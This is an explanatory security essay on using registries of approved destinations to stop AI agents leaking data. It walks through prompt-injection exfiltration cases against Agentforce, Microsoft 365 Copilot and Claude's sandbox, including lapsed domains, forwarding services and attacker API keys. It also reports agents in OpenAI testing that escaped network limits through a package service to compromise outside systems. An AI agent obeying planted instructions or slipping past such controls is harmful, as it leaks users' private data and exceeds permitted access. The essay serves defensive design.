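# Trusted sink registries: controlling where AI agents may send sensitive data

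## How an AI agent leaks data, and what a list of destinations can stop

A trusted sink registry lists the places where an AI agent may send data. For each place, it records an identity, how far to trust it, and the most sensitive data it may receive. An ordinary program holds the list and checks it before any data leaves, and the agent's language model cannot edit it. The idea dates from the early 1970s, when the military needed a way to stop programs from copying secret files into unclassified ones, and much of the theory from that period also applies to AI agents.

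An office manager at a small firm might have an AI assistant that reads her mail and files, looks things up on the web and sends messages for her. The assistant is built on a language model, which on its own only produces text. The model becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, which are functions that do things like open a file, fetch a web page or send an email. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives details such as an email's recipient, subject and body. A separate, conventional program called the runtime reads the request and either carries it out or rejects it. A registry applies after the model writes the request and before the runtime carries it out.

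Egress is any movement of data out of the system that the runtime controls. Sending mail is egress, and so is saving a file to a shared folder. Fetching a web page also counts, because the address in the request can carry data to whoever runs the site. If the firm rents its language model from an outside provider, every call to the model is egress too. A sink is the concrete destination that receives the data, such as a mailbox, a web service, a file, a Git remote (a copy of a code repository on another machine), a person, or a model provider. A recipient is a party that actually obtains the data when the operation runs. One sink can have many recipients. For example, a mailing-list address is a single sink but might have forty recipients.

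### Planted instructions and plain mistakes

Suppose a supplier's email contains, below the invoice, a paragraph asking the assistant to forward the payroll file to an outside mailbox. If the model complies as though the manager had asked, that is prompt injection. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the manager's request, the supplier's email and the results of earlier tool calls all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words), and the model cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Unlike jailbreaking, in which the user talks the model into misbehaving, prompt injection makes the user the victim.

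People plant such instructions on the open web, though most of what researchers have found is crude. *AI threats in the wild* (Google, 2026) reports a search of Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion pages each. Google's Gemini model sorted the suspicious passages, and human reviewers checked the results. Many were pranks or were meant to promote a site in search engines or keep AI readers away. A small number were meant to steal data, with little sign of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

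A larger academic study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), examined 1.2 billion addresses from the same archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight in a million. Site operators had written about four fifths of these injections. Across a wider set that included two other sources, about 70% of injections were in parts of the page that a browser never displays. The researchers then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised affected pages. Compliance with the injected instructions peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

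Those low numbers are a poor estimate of the risk to the office manager. Both studies searched for known phrasings and so missed unusual ones. They also looked at pages written for any machine that might read them, whereas someone who wants this firm's payroll can email the assistant repeatedly. If each message had an independent 1% chance of working, at least one in a hundred messages would succeed about 63% of the time. Attackers also appear to have become more deliberate since the two scans. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents.

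Data can also leak without an attacker. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all of the machine's environment variables (settings that programs keep in memory), which included live passwords. The passwords went to an external AI service. The leaks ran across ten sessions, which Udinmwen links to agents' lack of any institutional memory of past warnings. The account comes from NordLayer, a security vendor, and is weak evidence of how common such leaks are. But a filter that looks for malicious text would not have caught these leaks, because no malicious text was involved.

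### The lethal trifecta

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to have three things: access to private data, exposure to content the attacker can influence, and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. The office assistant has all three, as would almost any useful assistant. By mid-2025, Willison could list well over a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated the attack, including ChatGPT, Slack, Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities promptly, usually by blocking the route used to send data out.

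The assistant needs private data to answer a question about the budget, and it has to take in untrusted content to read incoming mail or the web. But most of the manager's legitimate messages go to a few dozen addresses, so letting the assistant send only to those would cause her little trouble on an ordinary day. The restriction also limits the damage from plain mistakes, which screening incoming mail would not do.

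NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* draws on six months of assessments of a range of agents by the company's red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses. Missing egress controls were one of four recurring failures. Where tight controls existed, the testers had to work through the agent itself, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. They recommend that operators block all outbound connections by default, except those on an allowlist, a short list of the destinations that the agent's tasks require.

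In the same tests, egress controls did not stop some agents from printing their credentials in the chat window when testers coaxed them to. A chat window is also a sink, but a list of network addresses does not cover it. Willison considers the ways to leak data almost limitless, since any tool that makes a web request, loads an image or offers the user a link can carry data out. Willison therefore advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta altogether. An allowlist is a compromise with that advice, because the assistant can still leak data to anyone on the list.

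### Labels and the flow rule

An allowlist treats a lunch order and the payroll file alike. To tell them apart, the runtime has to attach a label to each piece of data, recording how sensitive it is and often where it came from. Write L(x) for the sensitivity of data x. The registry, for its part, gives each sink s a sensitivity ceiling c(s), the highest sensitivity of data that the sink may receive. The flow rule is then a single comparison:

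x may go to s only if L(x) ≤ c(s).

The registry's trust level is a separate entry that records how far the firm can rely on the sink, regardless of the data. A well-run weather service might deserve a high trust level and still have a ceiling of zero, because it needs only public data.

The comparison comes from work at MITRE, a research organisation then advising the US Air Force. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, modelled a computer in which programs and files have ranked security classifications. Their model came to include a rule against "writing down", which means that a program running at the secret level may not write to an unclassified file. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, explains why this rule applies to programs and not people. An official with secret clearance may write an unclassified memo because the system's designers trust officials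 to leave the secrets out. A program might contain a Trojan horse, hidden code that copies the secret file while the program does the user's work. An agent that has just read a stranger's email poses much the same risk, because it may be following somebody else's instructions.

Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) generalized the idea and worked out how to label data computed from several sources. A result computed from a and b must have a label at least as high as each of theirs. Otherwise, a program forbidden to copy a could evade the rule by computing a + b with b set to zero and copying the result. The label need not be any higher, because a destination that may receive both a and b may also receive the combination. The combined label is therefore the least upper bound of the two, which on a simple ladder of levels is the higher one. Data may go to several sinks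 at once only if its label is no higher than the lowest ceiling among them.

Integrity needs its own scale, which measures how confident we can be that an attacker has not written or altered the data. Mixed data takes the lowest integrity level among its sources, since one altered source can corrupt the whole. Sandhu shows why a single label cannot track both sensitivity and integrity. Sensitivity rules let data move only to higher levels, while integrity rules let it move only to lower ones, so a program that had to follow both with one label could read and write only at its own level.

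Suppose the firm rates both sensitivity and integrity on four levels, numbered 0 to 3. Sensitivity runs from public (0) through internal (1) and confidential (2) to restricted (3). Integrity runs from text that anyone could have written (0) through text from known outsiders (1) and colleagues (2) to text from the manager herself (3).

| What the assistant reads | Sensitivity | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
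| Web page on pension rules | 0 | 0 |
| Supplier's email | 1 | 1 |
| Colleague's draft budget | 2 | 2 |
| Manager's payroll file | 3 | 3 |
| A summary that draws on all four | 3 | 0 |

The summary takes the highest sensitivity of its sources, max(0, 1, 2, 3) = 3, and the lowest integrity, min(0, 1, 2, 3) = 0. If the firm's accountant has a ceiling of 3, the assistant may send them the summary. The runtime refuses to send it to the supplier, whose ceiling is 1. It also refuses an email to the accountant with a copy to the supplier, because the effective ceiling is min(3, 1) = 1. A note based only on the web page and the supplier's own email would have sensitivity 1 and could go to the supplier.

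Labels are especially restrictive for a language model, because any part of its output may depend on anything it has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, concludes that for now the output has to carry the combined labels of all the inputs. So an assistant that opened the payroll file in the morning cannot confirm a lunch booking in the afternoon, even though the confirmation contains nothing secret. This build-up of restrictive labels is called label creep.

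One solution is declassification, a deliberate decision to let particular data go where its label would forbid. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) included something similar in its military security model. It exempted "trustworthy subjects" from the rule against writing data to a lower classification level, but only after someone had shown that the program would not leak. Nobody can yet show this for a language model, so the decision has to be made by a person or by a small program that does one fixed thing.

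### Three questions about a message

A plain allowlist checks only whether a destination is approved. That is enough to stop the assistant if a planted instruction tells it to mail the payroll file to an unknown address. It does not help if the assistant mistakenly attaches the payroll file to a reply to the supplier, whose address is on the list. The flow rule also checks whether this data may go to this destination, and it blocks the reply because the payroll file's level (3) is higher than the supplier's (1).

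A message can pass both checks and still be a leak. Suppose the firm has two clients, each with a ceiling of 2 because each regularly receives confidential drafts of its own contract. An email from one client contains a planted request for the other client's contract. The address is on the list, and a contract at level 2 may go to a sink with a ceiling of 2, so both checks pass. The leak is detectable because the destination came from the client's email, not from the manager. The runtime therefore also needs the integrity label to determine who chose the destination. An address taken from text of integrity 1 should not be enough on its own to determine where confidential data goes.

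Finer labels would catch this case too. Denning allows labels made of categories, such as medical, financial and criminal records, instead of ranked levels, and a firm could give each client's papers a category of their own. The set of labels would then be longer and more fragile. Tracking who chose the destination is difficult when a manager says "send the draft to whoever asked for it", because the email then legitimately supplies the address. Such tracking also does little to prevent mistakes. If the company in Udinmwen's report had itself set up the AI service and approved it for source code, the destination was on the list and the right party had chosen it. Only a limit on which data could go there would have stopped the passwords from leaving.

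### Why the check sits outside the model

The manager could not rely on a standing instruction telling the assistant never to send payroll data outside the firm. NVIDIA's testers encounter this kind of instruction more often than any other mitigation, sometimes with a second language model added to judge the first one's behaviour. They routinely defeat both, in many cases just by giving the agent a context in which the request looks legitimate. The rule and the attack both reach the model as text, and its response depends on which has more influence. Willison is similarly suspicious of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds.

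*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as an operating system treats an unknown program. The model's requests go to a reference monitor, a separate component that permits or rejects each action according to a written policy. No action may bypass it. The paper grants that more robust models reduce the number of successful attacks, but its security argument does not depend on them. A blocked message does no harm, whether it resulted from an injection, a mistake, or a goal of the model's own. Specialists from Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, take the same position in guidance reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*: "The model is never the control." They call refusing each tool call by default the most critical pattern in agent security.

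During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the models' own safeguards switched off, agents could not connect directly to the internet but could reach a shared service that supplied software packages. That service could make outbound requests, and the agents used it to get out and compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker was directing them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as a failure to apply the principle, since requests were leaving by a path that no check covered. That seems a better explanation than the sceptical one, that a capable enough agent will get around any restriction, but it means a lot depends on whoever draws up the list. The agents had good reason to use the package service, and the restriction did not account for where that service could forward their requests.

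## Salesforce Agentforce and Microsoft 365 Copilot: approved web addresses that led to attackers

The OpenAI agents got out through a service that their restrictions allowed. In 2025, security researchers reported similar gaps in two widely used business assistants, Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each had an allowlist of web addresses, and the data left through an address on the list. Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had lapsed, so anyone could buy it. Microsoft had approved one of its own services, which would fetch any outside address that a requester gave it.

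### ForcedLeak and the lapsed domain

Salesforce sells software for keeping customer and sales records. Its Agentforce agents read those records, answer employees' questions about them, draft messages and take actions. Companies can also put a Salesforce form called Web-to-Lead on their public websites. The software saves each submission among the customer records as a "lead", or possible customer, so anyone on the internet can write text that the agents will later read.

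Noma Labs' *ForcedLeak* (2025) describes how the security company's researchers exploited this in their own test set-up. Most of the form's fields hold 40 or 80 characters, but the description field holds 42,000, enough for detailed instructions. The researchers planted instructions there, then acted as an employee and asked the agent to look at the lead and answer its questions. The agent followed the planted instructions as well as the employee's. It looked up the email addresses of other leads and ended its reply with an image whose web address contained them. A browser automatically requests such an image to display it, so the stolen data went out in the request. This happened without the agent using a tool to send anything or the employee clicking a link.

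Salesforce had a control on that request: a content security policy, which is a set of lists that a website sends to the browser along with a page. Each list gives the places from which the page may load one kind of resource, such as images, scripts or fonts. Before requesting an image, the browser compares its address with the image list and makes the request only if an entry matches. An entry can be an exact host name or a wildcard that matches every name under a domain.

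Websites use these policies mainly to keep hostile material out. Salesforce's *Manage Trusted URLs*, a guide for administrators, describes their purpose as preventing cross-site scripting, an attack that gets a page to run a stranger's code. The risk there lies in the material an address sends back, and a picture from an unknown server can do little harm. But an agent with access to customer records can send data out with its requests, so the same list also controls where that data can go. The people who drew up the list may never have considered that.

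The image list on the Agentforce page had 22 domain entries. One was a wildcard for an expired domain with Salesforce's name in it. Noma's researchers bought the domain for $5 and set up a server to log whatever arrived. Because the domain was on the list, the browser sent the data to their server.

Noma's report gives the flaw a severity of 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard industry scale. Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July. Salesforce had its fixes in place by 8 September, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Noma published its findings on 25 September. It showed that the theft was possible but described no victims.

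### What Salesforce changed

Salesforce recovered the domain and introduced Trusted URLs Enforcement. Trusted URLs was an existing settings page where administrators approve external addresses. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that, from 8 September, an administrator had to approve any external address before an agent could generate or call it. Salesforce's own standard addresses stayed approved by default.

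PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that before displaying an agent's reply, the Salesforce web app replaces every address that is not on the trusted list with a placeholder. This includes addresses inside any formatting code the agent has written. The browser then has no untrusted address to request. The change also covers links that a person might click, which a content security policy's image list does not.

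Enforcement alone might not have stopped ForcedLeak. If the lapsed domain had been approved by default, the app would have left it in the reply. Recovering the domain kept attackers from using that address, and enforcement blocked the far larger number of addresses that nobody had approved.

Enforcement also depends on the quality of the list. According to an older version of *Manage Trusted URLs*, each entry has a name, an address, an optional description, an on/off checkbox, and a setting for what the address may be used for. It has no field for an owner, an expiry date, or when anyone last checked who controls the domain. Salesforce also adds its own addresses to every resource list and updates them regularly. The lapsed domain was probably one of these, since it had Salesforce's name in it and Salesforce recovered it. If so, a customer would not have found the problem by reviewing its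 own entries.

A list of domains fails in this way because the firm trusts an organisation, but the entry records only a name, which someone else can register if the organisation stops renewing it. Encryption does not help, since the new owner can get a valid certificate within minutes. A registry entry therefore needs three things that the Salesforce form lacked: an owner inside the firm who can say what the entry is for and whether anyone still uses it, an expiry date after which the runtime refuses the destination, and, before anyone extends that date, a new check that the same organisation controls the domain.

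If the firm checks its entries every 90 days and a domain changes hands the day after a check, the new owner has almost three months in which to receive data. A better rule is to end each entry no later than the domain's own registration and to check sooner if the registration details change. Some entries will then expire while people still need them, and images will fail to load. Complaints about these failures will reveal forgotten entries with less risk than leaving them in place until someone buys the domain, as Noma did.

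### EchoLeak and the approved service that passed data on

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant material from their mail, files and chats and giving it to a language model. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reports how researchers at Aim Labs, then part of Aim Security, got data out with a single email sent from outside the organisation. The email contained planted instructions. When an employee later asked Copilot about a topic the email mentioned, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in the retrieved material and put it in the address of an image.

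Several defences failed before the browser checked the allowlist. Microsoft ran a classifier to detect planted instructions, but the researchers wrote theirs as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned an assistant. Copilot also removed outside links and images from its replies, but missed those written in a less common format. The image address reached the employee's browser, where the page's content security policy was the last obstacle.

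The policy's image list had 29 distinct entries, almost all for Microsoft's own services, and none was reported to have lapsed. The researchers searched the approved services for one that would contact an outside address on request. A SharePoint feature for embedding outside content would do this, but only after the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from any address supplied to it, without requiring the employee to accept anything. The browser requested the image from Teams, which was on the list. The Teams server then contacted the researchers' server, using an address that contained the stolen data.

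A content security policy covers only the first of those two steps, because the browser enforces it only on requests that it makes itself. The second request came from Microsoft's server, so both Microsoft and the attacker received data, although only Microsoft was an approved sink. If Teams had instead redirected the browser to the outside address, the browser would have made the second request and the policy would have blocked it. The first request did include the outside address as a parameter, which is extra information at the end of a web address, but the browser compares the host name with the list and ignores the parameters.

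Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on the public record, dates the complete fix to May and the disclosure to 11 June. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3, while the US government's vulnerability database scored it at 7.5, and that Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Since two scores for the same flaw differ by 1.8 points, the 0.1-point difference between EchoLeak's 9.3 and ForcedLeak's 9.4 probably means little.

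Ravia writes that, as far as the team knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page, however, says that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. The two statements may describe different times, since Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches added such options. Either way, customers could not edit the list of approved image hosts, which Microsoft supplied.

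### Judging a service by where it forwards

Microsoft closed the Teams route, but data could still leave through another approved service, Microsoft's search engine Bing. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that started when an employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. An image request carried the data to Bing, whose servers then fetched the attacker's address through the image-search feature. Bing was on the list that Ravia had published a year earlier. Microsoft rated the new flaw critical and has fixed it.

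SearchLeak also showed that any check on a destination has to finish before the request is sent. Copilot converted dangerous formatting code into harmless text only after the reply was complete. The browser displayed the reply as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then.

Varonis advises companies to review every approved domain that fetches addresses supplied by users. A registry can turn that advice into a rule by treating everyone to whom a service can pass data as a recipient. Write R(s) for the set of sinks to which s can forward what it receives. The ceiling that counts is then the lowest among s and all of these:

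effective ceiling of s = min c(t), taken over t = s and every t in R(s).

Suppose the office manager's firm keeps its mail with Microsoft and allows restricted data there, so the mail service has a ceiling of 3. Microsoft also runs a preview service that will contact any server on the internet, including a stranger's, whose ceiling is 0. Even if the firm gives the preview service a 3 because it trusts Microsoft, the service's effective ceiling is min(3, 0) = 0, while Microsoft's trust level stays the same. The assistant may use the service to preview a public web page, but not with an address that contains anything from the firm's files.

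Finding out what R(s) contains is the hard part in practice. Ravia's team discovered the forwarding services only after what Ravia calls "tedious digging". Microsoft owned both the list and the services on it, and still overlooked the forwarding at least twice. A small firm that approves another company's domain is unlikely to do better. It can reduce the problem by approving particular operations instead of whole domains, so that "upload a file to our Teams channel" is one entry and "fetch a preview" is another, with its own ceiling.

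The operator of a forwarding service can also limit where it forwards. Reddy and Gujral list, among other defences, a media proxy that accepts only signed addresses with a time limit. A trusted program signs the address of each legitimate image in advance, and the proxy refuses any address without a valid signature. A language model that has followed planted instructions cannot produce a valid signature for an address it writes. The proxy therefore forwards only to approved destinations, and R(s) becomes a short, known list.

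### Whether tighter lists would have been enough

A defender of plain allowlists could blame both leaks on poorly kept lists, which were long, relied on wildcards and included services with no obvious need to supply images. Reddy and Gujral recommend blocking everything by default and allowing only the application's own domains, without wildcards. Some ways of tightening the lists would have prevented one of the leaks, but few would have prevented both.

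| Fix | ForcedLeak | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Exact host names instead of wildcards | No, since the buyer of a domain controls every name under it | Only if the Teams fetching service is left off the list |
| An owner, an expiry date and re-verification | Yes, if the entry ends before the domain changes hands | No, since Microsoft still owned the domain |
| Judging a service by where it forwards | No, since the buyer received the data directly | Yes |
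| Removing parameters from approved addresses | Only in the form Noma used | Yes |
| Removing unapproved addresses from replies | No, if the lapsed domain still counts as approved | No, since Teams was approved |
| Refusing images at addresses the model wrote | Yes | Yes |

Reddy and Gujral credit both a strict content security policy and an address allowlist with closing the Teams route, but they ran no experiments, and Copilot already had an allowlist. Their rule of allowing only the application's own domains would not have excluded Teams, since Microsoft owns it. The measures would close the route only if "strict" includes keeping forwarding services off the list, which requires knowing which services forward.

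They also suggest removing parameters from approved addresses. This would have worked well against EchoLeak, because the Teams service needed a parameter to specify what to fetch. It is a weaker defence against a lapsed domain. Noma's version put the stolen data in a parameter, but the domain's owner also receives the rest of the address, so the data could go there instead.

Even a list that passed all these tests would have to leave out domains where anyone can open an account. That is harder than it sounds, since Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses Google Docs as its sample entry.

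The last row of the table is close to what the flow rule would do. An image server supplies logos and pictures and needs none of the firm's data, so it should have a ceiling of 0. In both attacks the model had read confidential material before it wrote the image address, so the address would have had a label of at least 2. The runtime would have refused the request no matter who owned the domain or where the service forwarded it. The best reason to record a ceiling as well as an approval is that the ceiling works even when the firm is mistaken about the destination.

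The drawback is label creep, since an agent that has read a customer's order can no longer show a photo of the product. The firm can avoid this by letting the model name a product and having an ordinary program look up the photo's address in a fixed catalogue, so that the model can't put its own text into the address. This takes more work than adding a line to an allowlist, and it suits companies whose agents need only a known set of images.

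None of the fixes in the table covers data that leaves by another route. In September 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* reported SalesBleed, an attack that the security company Zenity had found. It began with the same public form as ForcedLeak, and it worked even though Salesforce had responded to ForcedLeak by removing untrusted addresses. The data left through DNS, the system computers use to look up website names. A lookup can carry data to the name owner's servers even if no page or image loads. Zenity reported the flaw in June, and Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August.

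Attackers can also get data out by email, a more ordinary route that a list of trusted web addresses does not restrict. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) records that Capsule Security again extracted data from Agentforce through a public form. According to Claw Times, the agent looked up customer records and emailed them to an outsider, and the researchers found no limit on how much it would send. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* page shows that in August 2025 the company had started requiring a person to confirm some other agent actions, including password resets and comments on customers' cases. After Capsule's disclosure, a spokesperson said that Agentforce now also asks for confirmation by default before sending email.

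## Claude's code sandbox: an approved domain shared with strangers

In the Salesforce and Microsoft cases, the data ended up on a server run by an outsider. An agent can also leak data to an attacker while the data stays on the approved company's servers, if the attacker is a customer of that company. Researchers demonstrated this with Anthropic's Claude three times between October 2025 and March 2026. The approved domain was Anthropic's own, and each time the files went into another customer's account.

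### A file upload under somebody else's key

When a user asks Claude for a spreadsheet or chart, Claude may write a program and run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment on Anthropic's servers. These programs often need packages of ready-made code, so the sandbox can connect to a few outside domains. Anthropic's help page for the feature, *Create and edit files with Claude*, lists 16 approved domains. Most belong to package libraries, but one is for Anthropic's API, which other programs use to access Claude.

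Network access is on by default for the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans, and off by default for new Enterprise organisations. The help page gives two different defaults for Team plans, off and "package managers only", so an administrator has to check the actual setting. Despite its name, the "package managers only" option also includes the API domain.

In October 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that the list included the API, which can store files for customers. Every customer uploads to the same web address, and each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. *Claude Pirate*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack that used this shared address. Rehberger planted instructions in a document, along with a key for a second account representing the attacker's. When the user asked Claude to summarise the document,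 Claude copied the user's latest conversation into a file and uploaded it with that key, and the file appeared in the second account. Each upload could carry up to 30 MB, and nothing prevented further uploads.

The attack worked on the first try. Claude then refused the planted instructions for some time, apparently because the key looked suspicious, until Rehberger reworked them.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, saying it considered this a model safety issue. Rehberger thought the default network setting was itself a security vulnerability and published the findings. On 30 October, Anthropic told Rehberger that such reports were in scope after all and that it had closed this one because of a process error.

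About eleven weeks after the first report, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that reads a folder on the user's computer. It ran its code in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer inside the real one. The VM could reach only a short list of domains, which again included the API. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared two days later. PromptArmor gave Cowork a folder of property documents and a Word file with hidden instructions, of the kind a user might download from a forum. Cowork uploaded a loan estimate, which included parts of Social Security numbers, to another customer's account without asking for approval. This test used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, the stronger Opus 4.5 sent out customer records by the same route.

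In March, *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) reported that the upload also worked from an ordinary Claude chat with no outside tools connected. The attack began with a link that opened a new chat and filled in a prompt containing invisible instructions.

### What Anthropic changed

TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported in January that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's VM. In late May, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that the VM now contains a proxy, a program that relays network traffic and can refuse it. The proxy intercepts requests to the API and passes only those carrying the token that Anthropic issued to that VM for that session, so it rejects a request with an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from an outside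 address, which could have let data out much as the Teams service did.

It is less clear whether the flaw remains in ordinary Claude chats. Luz wrote in an update on 27 May that Anthropic had fixed the invisible instructions and was still working on the remaining issues, including the upload. The help page still lists the API domain, but a customer cannot tell from this whether the flaw remains, because Cowork also has to reach the API and a list of domains would not show whether Anthropic has added a check on keys.

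Anthropic now treats the Cowork case as a failure of containment, much as Rehberger argued in October. It also says the model could not have helped, because there was "nothing anomalous for it to catch". This seems too strong, given how often Claude refused Rehberger's instructions. But refusals fail more often under repeated attempts. Anthropic reports that, on one benchmark of planted instructions, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt.

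### Which part of an address identifies the recipient

A domain name identifies a company's servers, but data sent there goes to a particular account, storage bucket, form or workspace, and on many services anyone can open one. Anthropic concludes that an allowlist entry is best understood as a "capability grant", because it approves everything a program can do through that domain. For Anthropic's API, that included uploading files to any customer's account.

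The flow rule does not help if the registry treats the whole domain as one sink. Suppose the office manager's firm gives its own Anthropic account a ceiling of 2, so that the assistant can work on confidential drafts, and strangers' accounts a ceiling of 0. A single entry for the domain has to cover them all:

c(domain) = min c(a), taken over every account a at the domain = min(2, 0) = 0.

With that ceiling, the assistant could not send a confidential draft to the model it runs on. If the firm enters 2 instead, confidential drafts could also go to a stranger's account. The firm therefore has to split the entry, either by path (the part of a web address after the domain) or by account. The table compares these options for four transfers of a draft at level 2. The path rule in the table permits only the address used to send questions to the model.

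| Transfer | Domain | Domain and path | Domain and account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to the model, firm's account | Admits | Admits | Admits |
| File upload, firm's account | Admits | Refuses | Admits |
| File upload, stranger's account | Admits | Refuses | Refuses |
| Question containing the draft, stranger's account | Admits | Admits | Refuses |

The path rule would have stopped Rehberger's upload, but it also stops the firm from storing its own files. It still lets the agent send the draft in a question using a stranger's API key. Rehberger had considered leaking data through chat this way before finding that file storage worked better. If the firm adds the upload path to the rule, it allows all four transfers. Only the account rule distinguishes transfers to the firm's account from transfers to a stranger's.

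Path rules work better for services that put the recipient in the address. A GitHub repository's address includes its owner's name, for instance, and an online form's address usually includes an identifier for the form. GitHub is on the list for Claude's sandbox, and Rehberger suspected that other approved domains would allow similar leaks. Anthropic notes in the network requirements for another product, Claude Science, that code uses the same GitHub domains to download a repository and to push changes. A registry could allow downloads from any repository and pushes only to the firm's own, but it would need a rule for each service about where in the request to find the recipient.

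### Credentials from the runtime

The runtime can attach the firm's credential to each request and refuse any request that arrives with a different one, so the agent can't choose which account to use. Cowork's proxy does something similar with its session token. The user's long-term credentials stay in the computer's password store, outside the VM, and Anthropic can cancel the token without affecting them.

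Hiding the firm's credentials from the agent is a separate protection. In coding sessions that it hosts, Anthropic keeps GitHub credentials on its servers and out of the session's VM, where an agent following planted instructions might steal them. This does not stop an attack like Rehberger's, which brought in a credential from outside, so the runtime also has to reject credentials that it did not supply.

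This remedy needs little from the service provider beyond the authentication it already performs, though short-lived tokens that permit only a few operations help if the provider offers them. The firm has more to do. Its proxy must decrypt each web request to read the credential, and it must recognise every form that a credential can take. AWS's *Perimeter implementation* explains that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, accepts credentials either in a header (a labelled line sent with a web request) or in the web address itself. A proxy that checked only the headers would miss a stranger's credential in the address. Firms that use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could add a credential check to its proxy, because Anthropic lets them customise the proxy with their own rules for outgoing traffic.

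The check covers only traffic that passes through the proxy. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Cowork's web search and web fetching bypass its network controls entirely. Anthropic says on its help page that connections to outside tools through MCP, a common standard for linking models to tools, also keep working whatever the network setting. The proxy can also have faults. Anthropic found that the widely used isolation software in its products had held up, but the allowlist proxy it had built itself had failed. Cowork's new check runs inside the VM, so code that gained full control of the VM might be able to get around it.

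### Tenant restrictions

Anthropic put the check inside the VM because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. A tenant-restriction header can supply that information. A firm's proxy adds this header to each outgoing request to list the tenants (customers' separate areas within a shared service) that the firm permits. The provider then refuses any request whose login or key belongs to a tenant not on the list.

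Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a version that covers API keys as well as logins. If Cowork's traffic went through such a proxy, Anthropic's servers would refuse an upload under a stranger's key. The firm would not need to keep its own list of the forms a credential can take, because the provider identifies the account making the request.

Providers have to build this check themselves, and only some have. *Configure Custom Headers* (2026), a page of Microsoft's documentation, lists ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub, Google Workspace, Slack and Dropbox among the services that accept such a header. The checks may cover different requests. OpenAI says its header for ChatGPT Enterprise restricts which workspaces a user can log in to. A check that ran only at login would miss a credential obtained elsewhere.

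Microsoft has faced that problem in its own services. *Global Secure Access and Universal Tenant Restrictions* (2026) gives the example of an employee who signs in to a private account at home, copies the access token to a work computer and uses it there to send data out. A login check on the firm's network doesn't catch this, because the employee never signs in from that network. Microsoft therefore also blocks tokens acquired outside the trusted network. Rehberger's planted key would also have passed a login check, because the attacker had obtained it in advance.

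If a stranger's web form accepts anonymous answers, an agent can send data through it without signing in, so the provider has no tenant to compare with the list. Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2* describes a second layer of protection, still in preview, that blocks anonymous access to forms, shared files and online meetings.

The header does not help with Claude's original sandbox, because that sandbox runs on Anthropic's servers and its traffic never passes through the customer's proxy. Anthropic offers the feature only to Enterprise customers and to organisations that use its developer console, so it is unavailable on the individual plans, where network access is on by default.

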